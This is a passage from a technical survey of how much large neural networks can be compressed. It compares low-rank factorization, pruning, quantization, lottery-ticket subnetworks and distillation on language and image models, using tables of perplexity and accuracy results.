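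| Parameters kept | Plain truncation | SVD-LLM | MPIFA | Increase in loss (MPIFA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16,063 | 7.27 | 5.69 | 0.04 |
| 80% | 18,236 | 8.38 | 6.16 | 0.12 |
| 70% | 30,588 | 10.66 | 7.05 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 39,632 | 16.11 | 8.81 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 53,179 | 27.19 | 12.77 | 0.85 |
| 40% | 65,072 | 54.20 | 21.25 | 1.36 |

The slack ratio in total parameters is therefore at least 1.1 at a tolerance of 0.1, 1.7 at 0.5 and 2 at 1.0. The bound of 1.1 is small, but the pruning results gave no bound for this model at a tolerance that strict.

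Even these modest figures somewhat overstate how well factorization works. MPIFA chose its factors using text from WikiText-2, which also supplies the test text. Sinha and Fleuret did the same, but also tested on C4, a collection of web pages. With 60% of LLaMA-7B's parameters kept, loss rose by 0.39 on WikiText-2 and by 0.95 on C4. A factorization fitted to one kind of text preserves the directions that this text uses, so a bound measured on the same text may not hold for the model's performance in general.

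Newer models seem harder to factor. MPIFA at 60% raised the loss of Llama-3-8B by 0.98, twice the increase for Llama-2-7B. *LowRankArena* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five published methods under identical conditions, without retraining. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best method raised the loss on C4 by 0.66 with 80% of the parameters kept and by 1.74 with 60%. The ranking of the methods changed from one model to another. Shao and colleagues also found that some published comparisons credit low-rank factorization with savings that came from storing numbers in fewer bits.

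Retraining improves low-rank models, as it did pruned ones. After Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a version of MPIFA that kept 55% of Llama-2-7B, its perplexity was 6.34, which corresponds to a loss only 0.15 higher than the original model's. Fine-tuning also lowered the perplexity of plain truncation at the same size from 69,128 to 9.24. So a slack ratio of about 1.8 is attainable at a fairly strict tolerance, and much of the apparent limit of low-rank factorization again comes from not retraining.

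### Low rank against pruning

Removing individual weights clearly beats low-rank factorization when both leave the same number of weights. Halving the number of weights in Llama-2-7B raised its loss by 0.24 with Wanda, a pruning method, and by 0.85 with MPIFA, a low-rank method. Storing the positions of the remaining weights brings the pruned network to 56% of its original storage, but MPIFA is still worse at 60%.

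The gap is wider on OPT-1.3B. *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) reports a perplexity of 27.28 for SVD-LLM on this model with 60% of the parameters kept. Jang and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, got 25.23 with 9.5% of the weights left. They retrained the network and the SVD-LLM result involved no retraining, so the comparison overstates the advantage of sparsity, but the difference in the share of weights kept is large.

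Low-rank factorization does better against pruning that has to follow a pattern. In 2:4 pruning, two of every four neighbouring weights must be zero, which suits some graphics processors and saves about 44% of memory. At equal memory on Llama-2-7B, Zhao and colleagues measured a perplexity of 9.68 for their method and 10.85 for the best 2:4 method, but after fine-tuning the two were about level (6.34 and 6.37). Comparisons with pruning that removes whole units are mixed. At 60% on Llama-3.1-8B, Shao and colleagues measured a C4 perplexity of 34.85 for LLM-Pruner, which removes whole units, and 51.82 for the best factorization. With 60% of Llama-2-7B, Sinha and Fleuret's method averaged 52% on five multiple-choice tests, and the best of four structured pruning methods averaged 53%.

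Part of the explanation is that sparsity and rank measure different things. The 4096 by 4096 identity matrix, which copies its input, has only 4096 nonzero entries, so pruning compresses it greatly. But all its singular values equal 1, so truncating it to half rank loses half the input. *CoSpaDi* (2025) builds each column of a matrix from a few patterns chosen out of a larger shared set, whereas a low-rank factorization builds every column from the same short list. On Llama-3-8B, *CoSpaDi* had a higher average accuracy than both SVD-LLM and 2:4 pruning with Wanda. The poor results for low rank therefore mean that trained weight matrices use most of their directions, but the matrices can still be redundant.

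### The low dimension of fine-tuning

People discussing how compressible networks are often cite a much more extreme result. In 2021, Aghajanyan, Gupta and Zettlemoyer fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters, on a new task by adjusting only 200 numbers. According to Urdshals and colleagues, this reached 90% of the performance of fine-tuning the full model.

The experiment restricts the weights to

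w = w₀ + Pz

where w₀ is the vector of all the pretrained weights, z is a short list of d trainable numbers, and P is a fixed matrix that spreads those d numbers over all the weights. Gradient descent changes only z. The intrinsic dimension of the fine-tuning problem is the smallest d that reaches the chosen level of performance.

This result helped motivate low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2022. LoRA is now a standard way to fine-tune. It freezes each weight matrix W and learns a low-rank correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so the layer uses W + BA. At rank 8, the correction to a 4096 by 4096 matrix has 65,536 trainable numbers, 0.4% as many as the matrix itself.

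Neither result makes the network smaller. The 200 numbers describe a change to w₀, so running the fine-tuned model still requires all 335 million weights of w₀. The low dimension suggests that pretraining had already supplied nearly everything the task required, which would be possible whether the pretrained network was close to minimal size or a thousand times larger. Urdshals and colleagues call the relation between the two quantities unclear. Ninety per cent of full performance is also a loose tolerance.

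The pruning results with ETAPS are similar. A small correction improved the performance of a heavily pruned network, but the correction worked only together with the hundreds of millions of weights it left unchanged.

Testing whether a whole network can have low rank requires constraining all of it. *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (2026) describes several methods that do this from the start of training. LORO trains a network whose matrices have a preset low rank. SLTrain and LOST add a sparse part to a low-rank part, which may be a sign that low rank alone is too restrictive.

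### How rounding works

Language models usually have 16-bit weights. Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value from a short list. It divides the weight by a scale s, rounds the result to the nearest permitted code, and multiplies the code by s when the weight is needed.

NVFP4, a 4-bit format that many 2026 models use, stores each weight as one of the codes 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6, multiplied by a scale shared with neighbouring weights. Dividing the weights 0.31, −0.12, 0.05 and 0.58 by a scale of 0.1 gives 3.1, −1.2, 0.5 and 5.8. These round to 3, −1, 0.5 and 6, so the stored weights are 0.3, −0.1, 0.05 and 0.6. Adding a fifth weight of 6.0 makes the first four much less precise, because the scale has to rise to 1 to fit it and they are then stored as 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5.

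For this reason NVFP4 gives every block of 16 weights its own 8-bit scale, for a total of 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits per weight. Clipping is another remedy. Urdshals and colleagues choose the range that gives the lowest loss and move any weight outside it to the nearest edge.

The choice of code can also depend on the layer's inputs. GPTQ, a common method, rounds a matrix one column at a time and after each column adjusts the remaining ones so that the layer's output on sample text changes as little as possible. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Replay the Curvature*, extended this to the choice of scales. For each block, they try several scales, carry out the adjustments each would cause within the block, and keep the scale with the smallest remaining error.

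### How many bits are enough

At about 4.5 bits per weight, the largest current models lose almost none of their benchmark performance. Ding and colleagues quantized Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, which kept 99.35% of its score across seven benchmarks, and Llama-3.3-70B, which scored 100.84% of the original. Rounding is unlikely to improve a model, so the 0.84% gain probably shows how noisy such scores are.

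*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, separates the effect of rounding weights from that of rounding activations, the intermediate values that a network computes. With 4-bit weights, the 375-billion-parameter model lost an average of 0.74 points over three benchmarks when activations were also 4-bit, lost 0.07 with 8-bit activations, and gained 0.75 with 16-bit activations. So rounding the weights to 4 bits did no measurable harm. Smaller models in the family were more sensitive, and the 7-billion-parameter model lost 1.2 points even at 8 bits.

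The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a finer test than benchmark scores. It compares the probabilities that the 4-bit and 16-bit versions of a model assign to each possible next token, over 2.1 million tokens of text from agent tasks. The average divergence was about 0.03, well within the strict tolerance of 0.1. This means the 4-bit version's loss would be about 0.03 higher than the 16-bit version's if the 16-bit version had generated each next token. However, only the model's expert blocks have 4-bit weights, and the rest stays at 16 bits.

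Measured in bits, the slack ratio is at least 16/4.5, or about 3.6, for the parts of these models that developers quantize. No other method discussed so far gives as large a ratio with as little loss. Using even fewer bits is harder but possible. *Large Language Model Compression with Global Rank and Sparsity Optimization* (2025) cites CALDERA, a method that adds a low-rank correction to a coarsely rounded matrix, as reaching less than 3 bits per weight on models of up to 70 billion parameters. Models trained for longer tend to need more bits.

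### Training at low precision from the start

A network can also learn with rounded weights from the start. The usual method stores every weight at high precision. At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss using rounded copies of the weights, then applies that gradient to the stored weights as if no rounding had happened. Small updates can accumulate in a stored weight until it rounds to a different permitted value. After training, only the rounded weights are needed.

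*Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* reports on language models trained this way at 1 to 8 bits. As with sparse training, the loss matched that of an ordinary network with fewer weights. A format's capacity, ρ, is the fraction of the weights that count as effective, like eff in the earlier formula. When only the weights were rounded, 2 bits gave the best trade-off between size and performance, so for a fixed amount of storage, many 2-bit weights worked better than a smaller number of more precise ones. The models had only 30 to 200 million parameters, so the result may not carry over to models a thousand times larger.

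The same experiments showed that one can predict ρ from how accurately a format stores random numbers drawn from a bell curve, without looking at any network or task. The saving from fewer bits therefore seems to reflect mostly the properties of number formats. Sixteen bits is more precision than weights of this kind need, but this is little evidence about whether gradient descent found a needlessly complicated solution.

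### Whether the savings multiply

The methods bound different quantities. A low-rank network has fewer parameters and needs fewer operations per input. A quantized network has the same weights, connected in the same way, and performs the same number of operations, so its slack in bits says nothing about a circuit measured in nonzero weights. (Someone who built the circuit from logic gates would count precision, because multiplying 16-bit numbers takes more gates than multiplying 4-bit ones.)

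Low-rank factorization works well in combination with fewer bits per weight. To reduce a model to 40% of its storage, one can keep 40% of the parameters at 16 bits, or 80% of them at 8 bits. *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) describes dividing the storage between rank and precision in this way. With LLaMA-7B at 40% of its size, Sinha and Fleuret's method had a perplexity of 13.67 with low rank alone and 8.61 with a storage scheme that mixes low rank and fewer bits, which cuts the increase in loss from 0.88 to 0.42. Since rounding to 8 bits does almost no harm, it makes sense to do that before reducing the rank.

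*Unified Scaling Laws* finds that a sparse, quantized network has a capacity close to the product of its capacities under sparsity alone and quantization alone, with errors of around 0.01 except at 2 bits. Each method therefore reduces capacity by about the same factor whether it is used alone or with the other.

The storage savings do not multiply so neatly, because of the fixed cost of recording positions. For 75% sparsity, that cost (0.81 bits per place in the matrix), the capacity of 0.622 from Frantar and colleagues and the product rule together give the following gains at equal loss:

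| Bits per weight | Storage per place, dense | Storage per place, 75% sparse | Gain from sparsity at equal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 4.81 | 2.1-fold |
| 4 | 4 | 1.81 | 1.4-fold |
| 2 | 2 | 1.31 | none (0.95) |

Going from 16 to 4 bits per weight saves a factor of 4, and 75% sparsity at 16 bits saves a factor of 2.1. Their product is 8.3, but using both saves only a factor of 5.5, even before subtracting the capacity lost to 4-bit rounding. At 2 bits, a dense network with fewer weights is about as good as a sparse one, and the product rule is also least accurate.

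## Lottery tickets and training small networks from the start

Most of the small networks described so far started out as large ones. They show that small solutions exist, but not whether gradient descent could have found them by training a small network from the start. Experience suggested that it could not, because sparse networks trained from scratch were usually less accurate than networks pruned to the same sparsity. Work on "lottery tickets" has since shown that some sparse networks do train well on their own. How strongly this supports the idea that gradient descent can find small solutions without a large network depends on where the sparse networks' structure and starting weights came from.

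### Training, pruning and resetting

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that a large network contains small subnetworks that could have learned the task alone, given the right starting weights. Their procedure for finding one has four steps:

1. Give a network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the weights that ended up smallest. The record of which positions survive is the mask.
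4. Set each surviving weight back to its value in the saved copy, then train the survivors alone.

If the weights left after pruning match the full network's accuracy without needing more training steps, they are a winning ticket. The smallest tickets came from repeating the process and removing about 20% of the remaining weights each time. Reaching 3.5% of the original weights takes 15 rounds, since 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 0.035, and each round requires a full training run.

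Frankle and Carbin first tested LeNet, a network with 266,000 weights, on the MNIST set of handwritten digits. Tickets with 21% of the weights learned fastest, reaching their lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. As the tickets shrank, accuracy first rose, then fell back to the full network's level at 3.6% of the weights, or about 9,600. LeNet's slack ratio is therefore at least 28 with no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, three other networks stayed above their original accuracy until only about 2% of the weights were left. One of these had 4.3 million weights, all but 38,000 of them in its last few layers, so its design accounts for much of its slack.

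The control experiment keeps the mask but draws new random starting weights. With 21% of LeNet's weights remaining, the network with new starting weights took 2.5 times as long as the ticket to reach its lowest loss and was half a percentage point less accurate. The two networks had identical connections, so the difference came from the starting weights.

In April 2026, Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network of about 814,000 weights, averaging over five runs:

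| Network | Weights kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 100% | 84.87% |
| Ticket | 30% | 84.74% |
| Ticket | 10% | 83.72% |
| Ticket | 5% | 81.48% |
| Structure of the 10% ticket, new random weights | 10% | 80.92% |

At 10%, using the original starting weights added 2.80 points. That ticket still falls 1.15 points short of the full network, so it is not strictly a winning ticket. The 30% ticket is a winning ticket because its shortfall was within the noise. This experiment therefore establishes a slack ratio of about 3.3 without loss.

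### Resetting to an early training step

The procedure worked less well on larger networks. Frankle and Carbin found no tickets in VGG-19, an image classifier with 20 million weights, at its usual learning rate (the step size in gradient descent) of 0.1. They did find tickets when the rate rose gradually from zero (warmup). On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, resetting to the starting weights failed. *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) reports that resetting the remaining weights to their values from slightly later in training fixes this. For ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, resetting to the values from 4.4% of the way through training gave a subnetwork with 30% of the weights and no drop in accuracy.

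Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) looked for the reason in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained two copies of a network on the same data in different random orders, then measured the error of networks on the straight line between the two trained sets of weights, such as their average. If the error stays flat along the line, both copies have landed in the same valley of the loss and the network is stable, but if it rises, they have landed in different valleys.

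Very sparse tickets reached full accuracy only when they were stable in this sense. LeNet's tickets were stable from the start. On CIFAR-10, tickets for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 became stable after 0.8% and 1.6% of training, while tickets for ResNet-50 became stable after 5.5%. When trained from its initial weights instead, ResNet-50's ticket scored 73.7%, which was 2.4 points below the full network and about the same as the 73.4% it scored with new random weights.

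The early step may not be essential. In *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, Maene, Li and Moens (2021) used a training method that is stable from the start and could then reset large networks to their starting weights. Their experiments also suggest that tickets train back to the regions the dense network had already found. They conclude that finding these tickets required the dense training.

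Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022) describe the geometry in more detail in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. A mask confines training to a slice of weight space in which every deleted weight is zero. Deleting the smallest 20% of a trained network's weights moves it a short distance onto such a slice. Training can return the reset subnetwork to the low-loss valley that the trained network was in if the slice passes through that valley; otherwise, the ticket fails to reach full accuracy. The loss rises too steeply around the trained weights for the network to stay in the valley when too many are deleted at once, so the procedure has to remove them gradually.

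Each ticket lies in the same low-error region as the one before it, but on ImageNet the error rises along the path between the earliest and the sparsest successful networks. The final ticket therefore comes from the dense solution but has drifted somewhat, so it isn't just a trimmed copy.

### When new random weights are enough

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They took the structures produced by several pruning methods, gave them new random weights, and trained them from scratch, often with more passes through the data to make up for the smaller network using less computation per step.

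When pruning removed whole channels (the convolutional equivalent of hidden units), the restarted networks did at least as well as the pruned and fine-tuned ones. A thinned ResNet-34 reached 72.9% on ImageNet from a random start, compared with 72.3% after pruning and fine-tuning and 73.3% for the full network. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) disputes part of this, finding that pruned networks do better when their fine-tuning uses a suitable learning rate. This criticism doesn't affect the result that matters for reachability, which is that the restarted network came within half a point of the full one.

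Removing individual weights gave more mixed results. On CIFAR-10, VGG-19 with 95% of its convolutional weights removed reached 93.6% accuracy when trained from a random start, level with the full network. PreResNet-110 at the same sparsity reached 91.6%, compared with 92.4% after pruning and fine-tuning and 95.0% for the full network. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 with only 60% removed reached 74.9% from a random start and 76.1% after fine-tuning.

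Liu and colleagues then compared tickets with random restarts directly and traced much of the disagreement with Frankle and Carbin to the learning rate. These are their accuracies for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with 95% of the weights removed in one step:

| Learning rate | Full network | Original starting weights | New random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92.69% | 92.58% | 91.83% |
| 0.1 | 93.76% | 93.18% | 93.05% |

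The original weights help by 0.75 points at the low learning rate (0.01) and hardly at all at the high one (0.1). The high rate also gives better networks overall, and even the random restart at 0.1 beats the ticket at 0.01. The benefit at the low rate fits the later stability results, in which a low rate or a warmup also makes small-network tickets stable from the start. Johannsen's base rate was 0.01, so the 2.80-point advantage in the replication appeared at a rate where Liu and colleagues would expect one.

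Whether the starting weights matter also depends on how much of the network is pruned. Frankle and Carbin confirmed that VGG-19 could lose up to 80% of its weights and still train well from new random weights. Beyond 80%, the original starting weights became important. They found winning tickets with as little as 1.5% of the weights when they used learning-rate warmup.

So random starting weights are usually enough when pruning removes whole channels, or when it removes a moderate share of the individual weights from an oversized network. At extreme sparsity and on harder tasks, the remaining connections need starting weights from the original network, often taken from early in its training.

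### Subnetworks that need no training

A stronger version of the hypothesis holds that a large enough network with random weights already contains a subnetwork that is accurate without any training of its weights. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) found masks, which specify the weights to delete, that gave untrained networks 86% accuracy on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10. Guessing would score 10% on either dataset. Ramanujan and colleagues then found a subnetwork of a random Wide ResNet-50 that was as accurate on ImageNet as a trained ResNet-34.

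The theory behind this starts from a single weight. Suppose we want a connection with weight 0.37 and have five random numbers to build it from: 0.82, −0.55, 0.31, −0.24 and 0.09. The best single number is 0.31, which is off by 0.06. But 0.82 − 0.55 + 0.09 = 0.36, which is off by only 0.01. Sums do better because n numbers have 2ⁿ subsets. To come within ε of a target,

- picking one number takes about 1/ε candidates
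- picking a subset takes about log(1/ε) candidates, times a constant

For an error of 0.001, that is roughly a thousand candidates in the first case and a dozen or two in the second.

Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, turned this into a theorem about whole networks. They replace each connection of a target network with several parallel paths through an extra layer of random weights, and delete paths until the remaining ones add up to the right value. The units in these networks are ReLUs, which pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones into zero. A ReLU would cut off half of the signal, so the construction handles the positive and negative parts separately:

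wx = ReLU(wx) − ReLU(−wx)

Pensia and colleagues showed that a random network twice as deep as the target and wider by a factor of order log(dl) contains a close approximation of any target with l layers of width d, for a fixed error and probability of failure. The theorem covers fully connected networks whose weight matrices are not too large, on inputs of bounded size. An earlier proof by Malach and colleagues, which in effect matched each target weight with a single random weight, required the random network to be wider by a factor of order d⁴l². Pensia and colleagues also showed that the logarithmic factor is close to the best possible for networks with two layers.

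The subnetwork uses several weights for every weight of the target, so it is larger and gives a weaker bound on minimal size than the target does. Finding it still requires learning, because the mask holds the information that the trained weights would otherwise have held. Choosing a subset of n numbers takes n yes-or-no decisions, and n is about log₂(1/ε), which is also roughly the number of bits needed to write down a weight to within ε.

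*LotteryCodec* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this to image compression. The sender and receiver generate the same random network from a shared seed, and the sender stores a picture as a mask over that network, plus a compact code and a small helper network. Each mask entry takes at most one bit, while a trained weight in comparable formats typically takes more than 13.

Finding the best subset is NP-hard in general, but a common practical method gives every weight a score and keeps the weights with the highest scores. It trains the scores by gradient descent while the weights stay at their random values. *Double-Scoring* (2026) describes a modified version that reliably finds such subnetworks with about as much compute as ordinary training. This is far less compute than fifteen rounds of pruning, but it still requires a training run over the large network.

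### How much information a mask holds

A winning ticket differs from an ordinary small untrained network because its mask comes from training the dense network on the data. The ticket therefore contains information from that training before its own training starts. Suppose the original network had a million weights and the ticket keeps 10% of them. At the 0.47 bits per position worked out earlier for 90% sparsity, recording which 100,000 weights survive takes about 469,000 bits, or about 4.7 per surviving weight.

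The figure of 469,000 is an upper bound on the information the mask holds about the task. The true amount is probably much lower, because part of any mask only reflects the random starting weights and many different masks would presumably work equally well. The upper bound for a channel-pruned structure is far smaller. Liu and colleagues' version of VGG-16 with 60% of its channels removed is fully described by 13 channel counts, which take about 100 bits to write down. They were also able to copy the pattern from a pruned VGG-16 to design a thinner VGG-19 for a different dataset, without first training a large network on that dataset. Their channel-pruning results are therefore better evidence of reachability than any lottery ticket.

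Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, count the mask's information as part of a network's size. Their effective parameter count is

effective parameters ≈ nonzero weights + information the mask holds about the training data

up to constant and logarithmic factors. If we ignore those factors and take the ceiling, the ticket in the example has 569,000 effective parameters, well over half of the original million. A network with the same number of weights and a random mask has 100,000.

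Kumar and colleagues prove that this count limits how smoothly a network can fit noisy data, meaning how little its output changes when the input changes slightly. They use the result to explain why methods that choose the mask before training have repeatedly failed. In the experiments they cite, the best-known of these methods barely beat deleting weights at random, but they improve steadily when the network gets some training first. The theorem covers only one property of networks, so it makes the failures less surprising but doesn't prove that they were inevitable. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, still described finding tickets in advance as impractical after years of attempts.

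### What a ticket preserves

The exact starting values seem to matter less than the original experiments implied. Zhou and colleagues could replace a ticket's starting weights and still train it successfully, as long as each weight kept its sign.

Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, studied the question in networks small enough to interpret. The networks evaluate a logical formula that is true when all four variables in at least one clause are true. A trained hidden unit can detect a clause by giving positive weight to all four of its variables, which works as a soft AND. Other units learn a complementary pattern, with one positive and three negative weights, and count as evidence against. Because these patterns are known in advance, Bebchuk and Shavit could measure how closely each unit matched one at any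 point in training.

In their main example, the mask keeps 25% of the weights in the hidden layer:

| Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dense network, trained | 97.8% |
| Mask applied to the trained weights | 72.5% |
| Mask applied to the starting weights, no training | 85.6% |
| Ticket after training | 96.3% |

Applying the mask to the random starting weights gave 85.6% without training, because deleting the other weights made many of the clause patterns appear. The mask kept places where the starting weights were already close to a useful pattern. Dense training had also ruled out some places that were just as close but belonged to units already used for several clauses.

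After its own training, the ticket preserved a compatible set of clause patterns, but it often detected a clause with a different unit from the one the dense network had used. Bebchuk and Shavit claim this only for small networks that compute logical formulas. This toy case bears on the earlier question of whether a retrained sparse network computes its answers in the same way as the original.

The term "ticket" is also used in fine-tuning, for a subset of weights that is trained while the rest stay fixed. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 language models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but let only a random 1% of the weights change. Nearly all of the 20 random subsets they tried matched or beat full fine-tuning, although any two shared almost no weights. Performance collapsed only when fewer than about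 0.01% of the weights could change.

These masks are random and therefore contain no information about the task. But the model still needs the other 99% of its weights to run, so the result, like the fine-tuning of RoBERTa with 200 numbers, does not bound how small the whole network could be.

### Existence and reachability

Frankle and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments allow a direct comparison between the small networks that exist and those that gradient descent can reach on its own. The researchers looked for the sparsest subnetworks that still trained to within 0.2 points of the full network's accuracy. They tried both random masks and masks from iterative pruning, each time resetting the weights to their values at various early training steps.

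| Network | Full size | Random mask | Mask from pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 274,000 | 80% of weights (ratio 1.25) | 13.4% of weights (ratio 7.5) |
| VGG-16 | 14.7 million | 16.8% of weights (ratio 6) | 1.2% of weights (ratio 83) |

The last column gives lower bounds on the slack ratio at a much stricter tolerance than any at which pruned language models have shown comparable ratios. The large ratio for VGG-16 largely reflects how oversized the original network was. Its smallest ticket, with about 176,000 weights, is smaller and more accurate than an unpruned ResNet-20.

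With a random mask, gradient descent needed 6 times as many weights as the smallest ticket for ResNet-20 and 14 times as many for VGG-16. These factors probably overstate the gap, because random masks are a crude way to build a small network and a well-designed dense one might do better. Still, when a network has few spare weights, gradient descent regularly fails to find small solutions that are known to exist. A student network exactly as large as its teacher can get stuck in a similar way.

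This is evidence against treating gradient descent as a general search for the smallest circuit, but it does not show that training a large network produces a needlessly large solution. Frankle and Carbin conjectured that gradient descent finds and mainly trains a well-initialized subnetwork, and that large networks learn more easily because they contain more candidates. If so, a trained network's effective size could be far below its parameter count. They did not test the conjecture, and later evidence supports it only in part. The mask comes from training the dense network, so that training must put some of the small solution's structure in place. But Paul and colleagues found that the retraining in each round produces the new small weights to delete. After its first training run, the dense network still relied on weights that the final ticket would drop.

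## Distillation and smaller models that match larger ones

The small networks in the lottery-ticket experiments learned from labels, and their success depended a good deal on their starting weights. Distillation instead gives a small network (the student) better targets by training it to reproduce the probabilities that a larger trained network (the teacher) assigns to every possible answer. Some students perform nearly as well as teachers almost twice their size. The implication for the slack ratio depends on how much of this is due to unused capacity in the teacher and how much to better training of the student.

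### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

A network that chooses between classes computes a score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature, T, is normally 1. Raising it brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order. Suppose a network's scores for a photograph of a car are 10 for "car", 4 for "truck" and 0 for "carrot". At T = 1 the probabilities are about 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%. At T = 4 they are about 77%, 17% and 6%.

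The student's loss compares its probabilities with the teacher's at the same temperature:

loss = −T² × Σᵢ pᵢ(teacher) × log pᵢ(student)

This loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities agree. The factor T² compensates for the gradients, which otherwise shrink by roughly that factor as the temperature rises. At high temperatures, minimizing this loss comes close to matching the teacher's scores directly, including its scores for very unlikely classes, which barely affect the loss at T = 1. Developers often add the ordinary loss on the correct answers.

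These targets carry more information per example than labels do. A label for a handwritten digit picks one of ten classes, which is at most 3.3 bits. The teacher's probabilities also show how much a particular 2 resembles a 3 or a 7. They help further with language, because a passage can usually continue in several ways and the training text contains only one of them. If a certain word follows a passage 30% of the time, estimating that figure from text alone with a standard error of 5 percentage points would take about 84 copies of the passage, whereas the teacher supplies its own estimate with every copy. In practice, networks trained on text need fewer copies because they also learn from similar passages.

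Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and colleagues. On the MNIST digits, their large network made 67 test errors, and a network with about half as many weights made 146 when trained on labels alone. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74. That gives a slack ratio of about 1.9 at a very strict tolerance. However, the large network was trained with regularization and shifted copies of the images, and the smaller network's labels-only training used neither. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from passing on the benefits of a better training procedure.

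"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a speech-recognition experiment in which ten networks of 85 million weights each, with their predictions averaged, classified 61.1% of short stretches of sound correctly. A single network trained on labels classified 58.9% correctly, and one of the same design and size distilled from the ten classified 60.8% correctly, so the gain of 1.9 points came entirely from the training method.

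### When ordinary training catches up

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect for language models. The students and teachers had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of web text. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, at a temperature of 1, and on different text from the teacher's. Some runs varied the students' size and training with fixed teachers, while others varied the teachers with fixed students.

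They fitted the results with

student's loss = L + H × (A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ)ᵏ

H = L^(−c) × [1 + (L/(d × M))^(1/f)]^(−gf)

where L is the teacher's loss, N the student's size, D the number of tokens it trains on, and M the loss it would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The remaining letters are positive constants. The formula predicts the measured losses to within about 1%. The teacher's size does not appear in it, because teachers of different sizes with the same loss produced equally good students.

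H describes how hard the teacher is to imitate, and it grows as the teacher's loss falls. A better teacher therefore sets a lower target loss, but the student has more trouble reaching it. Past a certain point, improving the teacher makes the student worse, an effect researchers call the capacity gap.

The most important finding for the slack ratio is that ordinary training overtakes distillation when the student has enough tokens or compute, though larger students need more of either. This happens even when the teacher's compute isn't counted. With plenty of data, ordinary training finds the best solution the network's size allows, while a distilled student generally remains limited by its teacher. If the compute budget also has to cover training a teacher, ordinary training always gives the better model.

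Distillation seems to help a small network reach the best performance its size allows sooner, rather than raise that limit. In ordinary training, part of a network's loss comes from its limited size and part from limited data. A student with better targets can reduce the part that comes from limited data, and so match its teacher despite being smaller. The student's size is still a valid upper bound on the minimal size needed for that performance. But longer training would have improved the teacher too, and the student might not match the improved teacher. Some of the teacher's apparent unused capacity is therefore a result of undertraining, and the teacher may have little or no capacity that is really unused.

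### Models made by pruning and then distilling

Developers now often prune a large model, then train the pruned model with the original as its teacher. Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA reduced a mixture-of-experts model from 120.7 to 75.3 billion total parameters, and from 12.8 to 9.3 billion active ones (Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues, 2026, *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B*). They pruned it in three stages, with 120 billion tokens of distillation between and after the stages, then distilled further on long texts and finished with a little reinforcement learning. The average score over a broad set of benchmarks fell from 71.9 to 70.7. If we accept a loss of about one point, the slack ratio is at least 1.6 for total parameters and 1.4 for active ones.

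The compressed model kept between 9% and 62% of the original's active expert capacity, depending on the layer, with more left in certain middle and late layers. Pruning everything in one stage lowered the benchmark average by 0.57 points, a small difference compared with the effect of gradual pruning at high sparsity.

The French company Mistral went further with its Ministral 3 models, which Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Ministral 3*, describe. They pruned a 24-billion-parameter model to 14 billion, distilled it, pruned the result to 8 billion, and repeated the process to reach 3 billion. The models trained on between 1 and 3 trillion tokens. These are their scores before fine-tuning:

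| Test | Parent, 24B | 14B | 8B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 71.6 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 63.0 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 51.3 | 43.6 | 35.7 | 23.3 |

The slack ratio depends heavily on the test. On MATH, even the smallest model beats the parent, so the ratio is at least 8. On MBPP, it is 1.7 with no loss. On TriviaQA, no model comes within four points of the parent. Pruning alone can hardly explain the MATH result, since removing weights does not teach a model mathematics. In a separate test with the 3-billion model, a teacher already fine-tuned to follow instructions improved mathematics and coding considerably but factual recall hardly at all, which may explain part of the pattern. Mistral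 also observed the capacity gap, as a larger and more capable teacher gave worse results in this phase of training.

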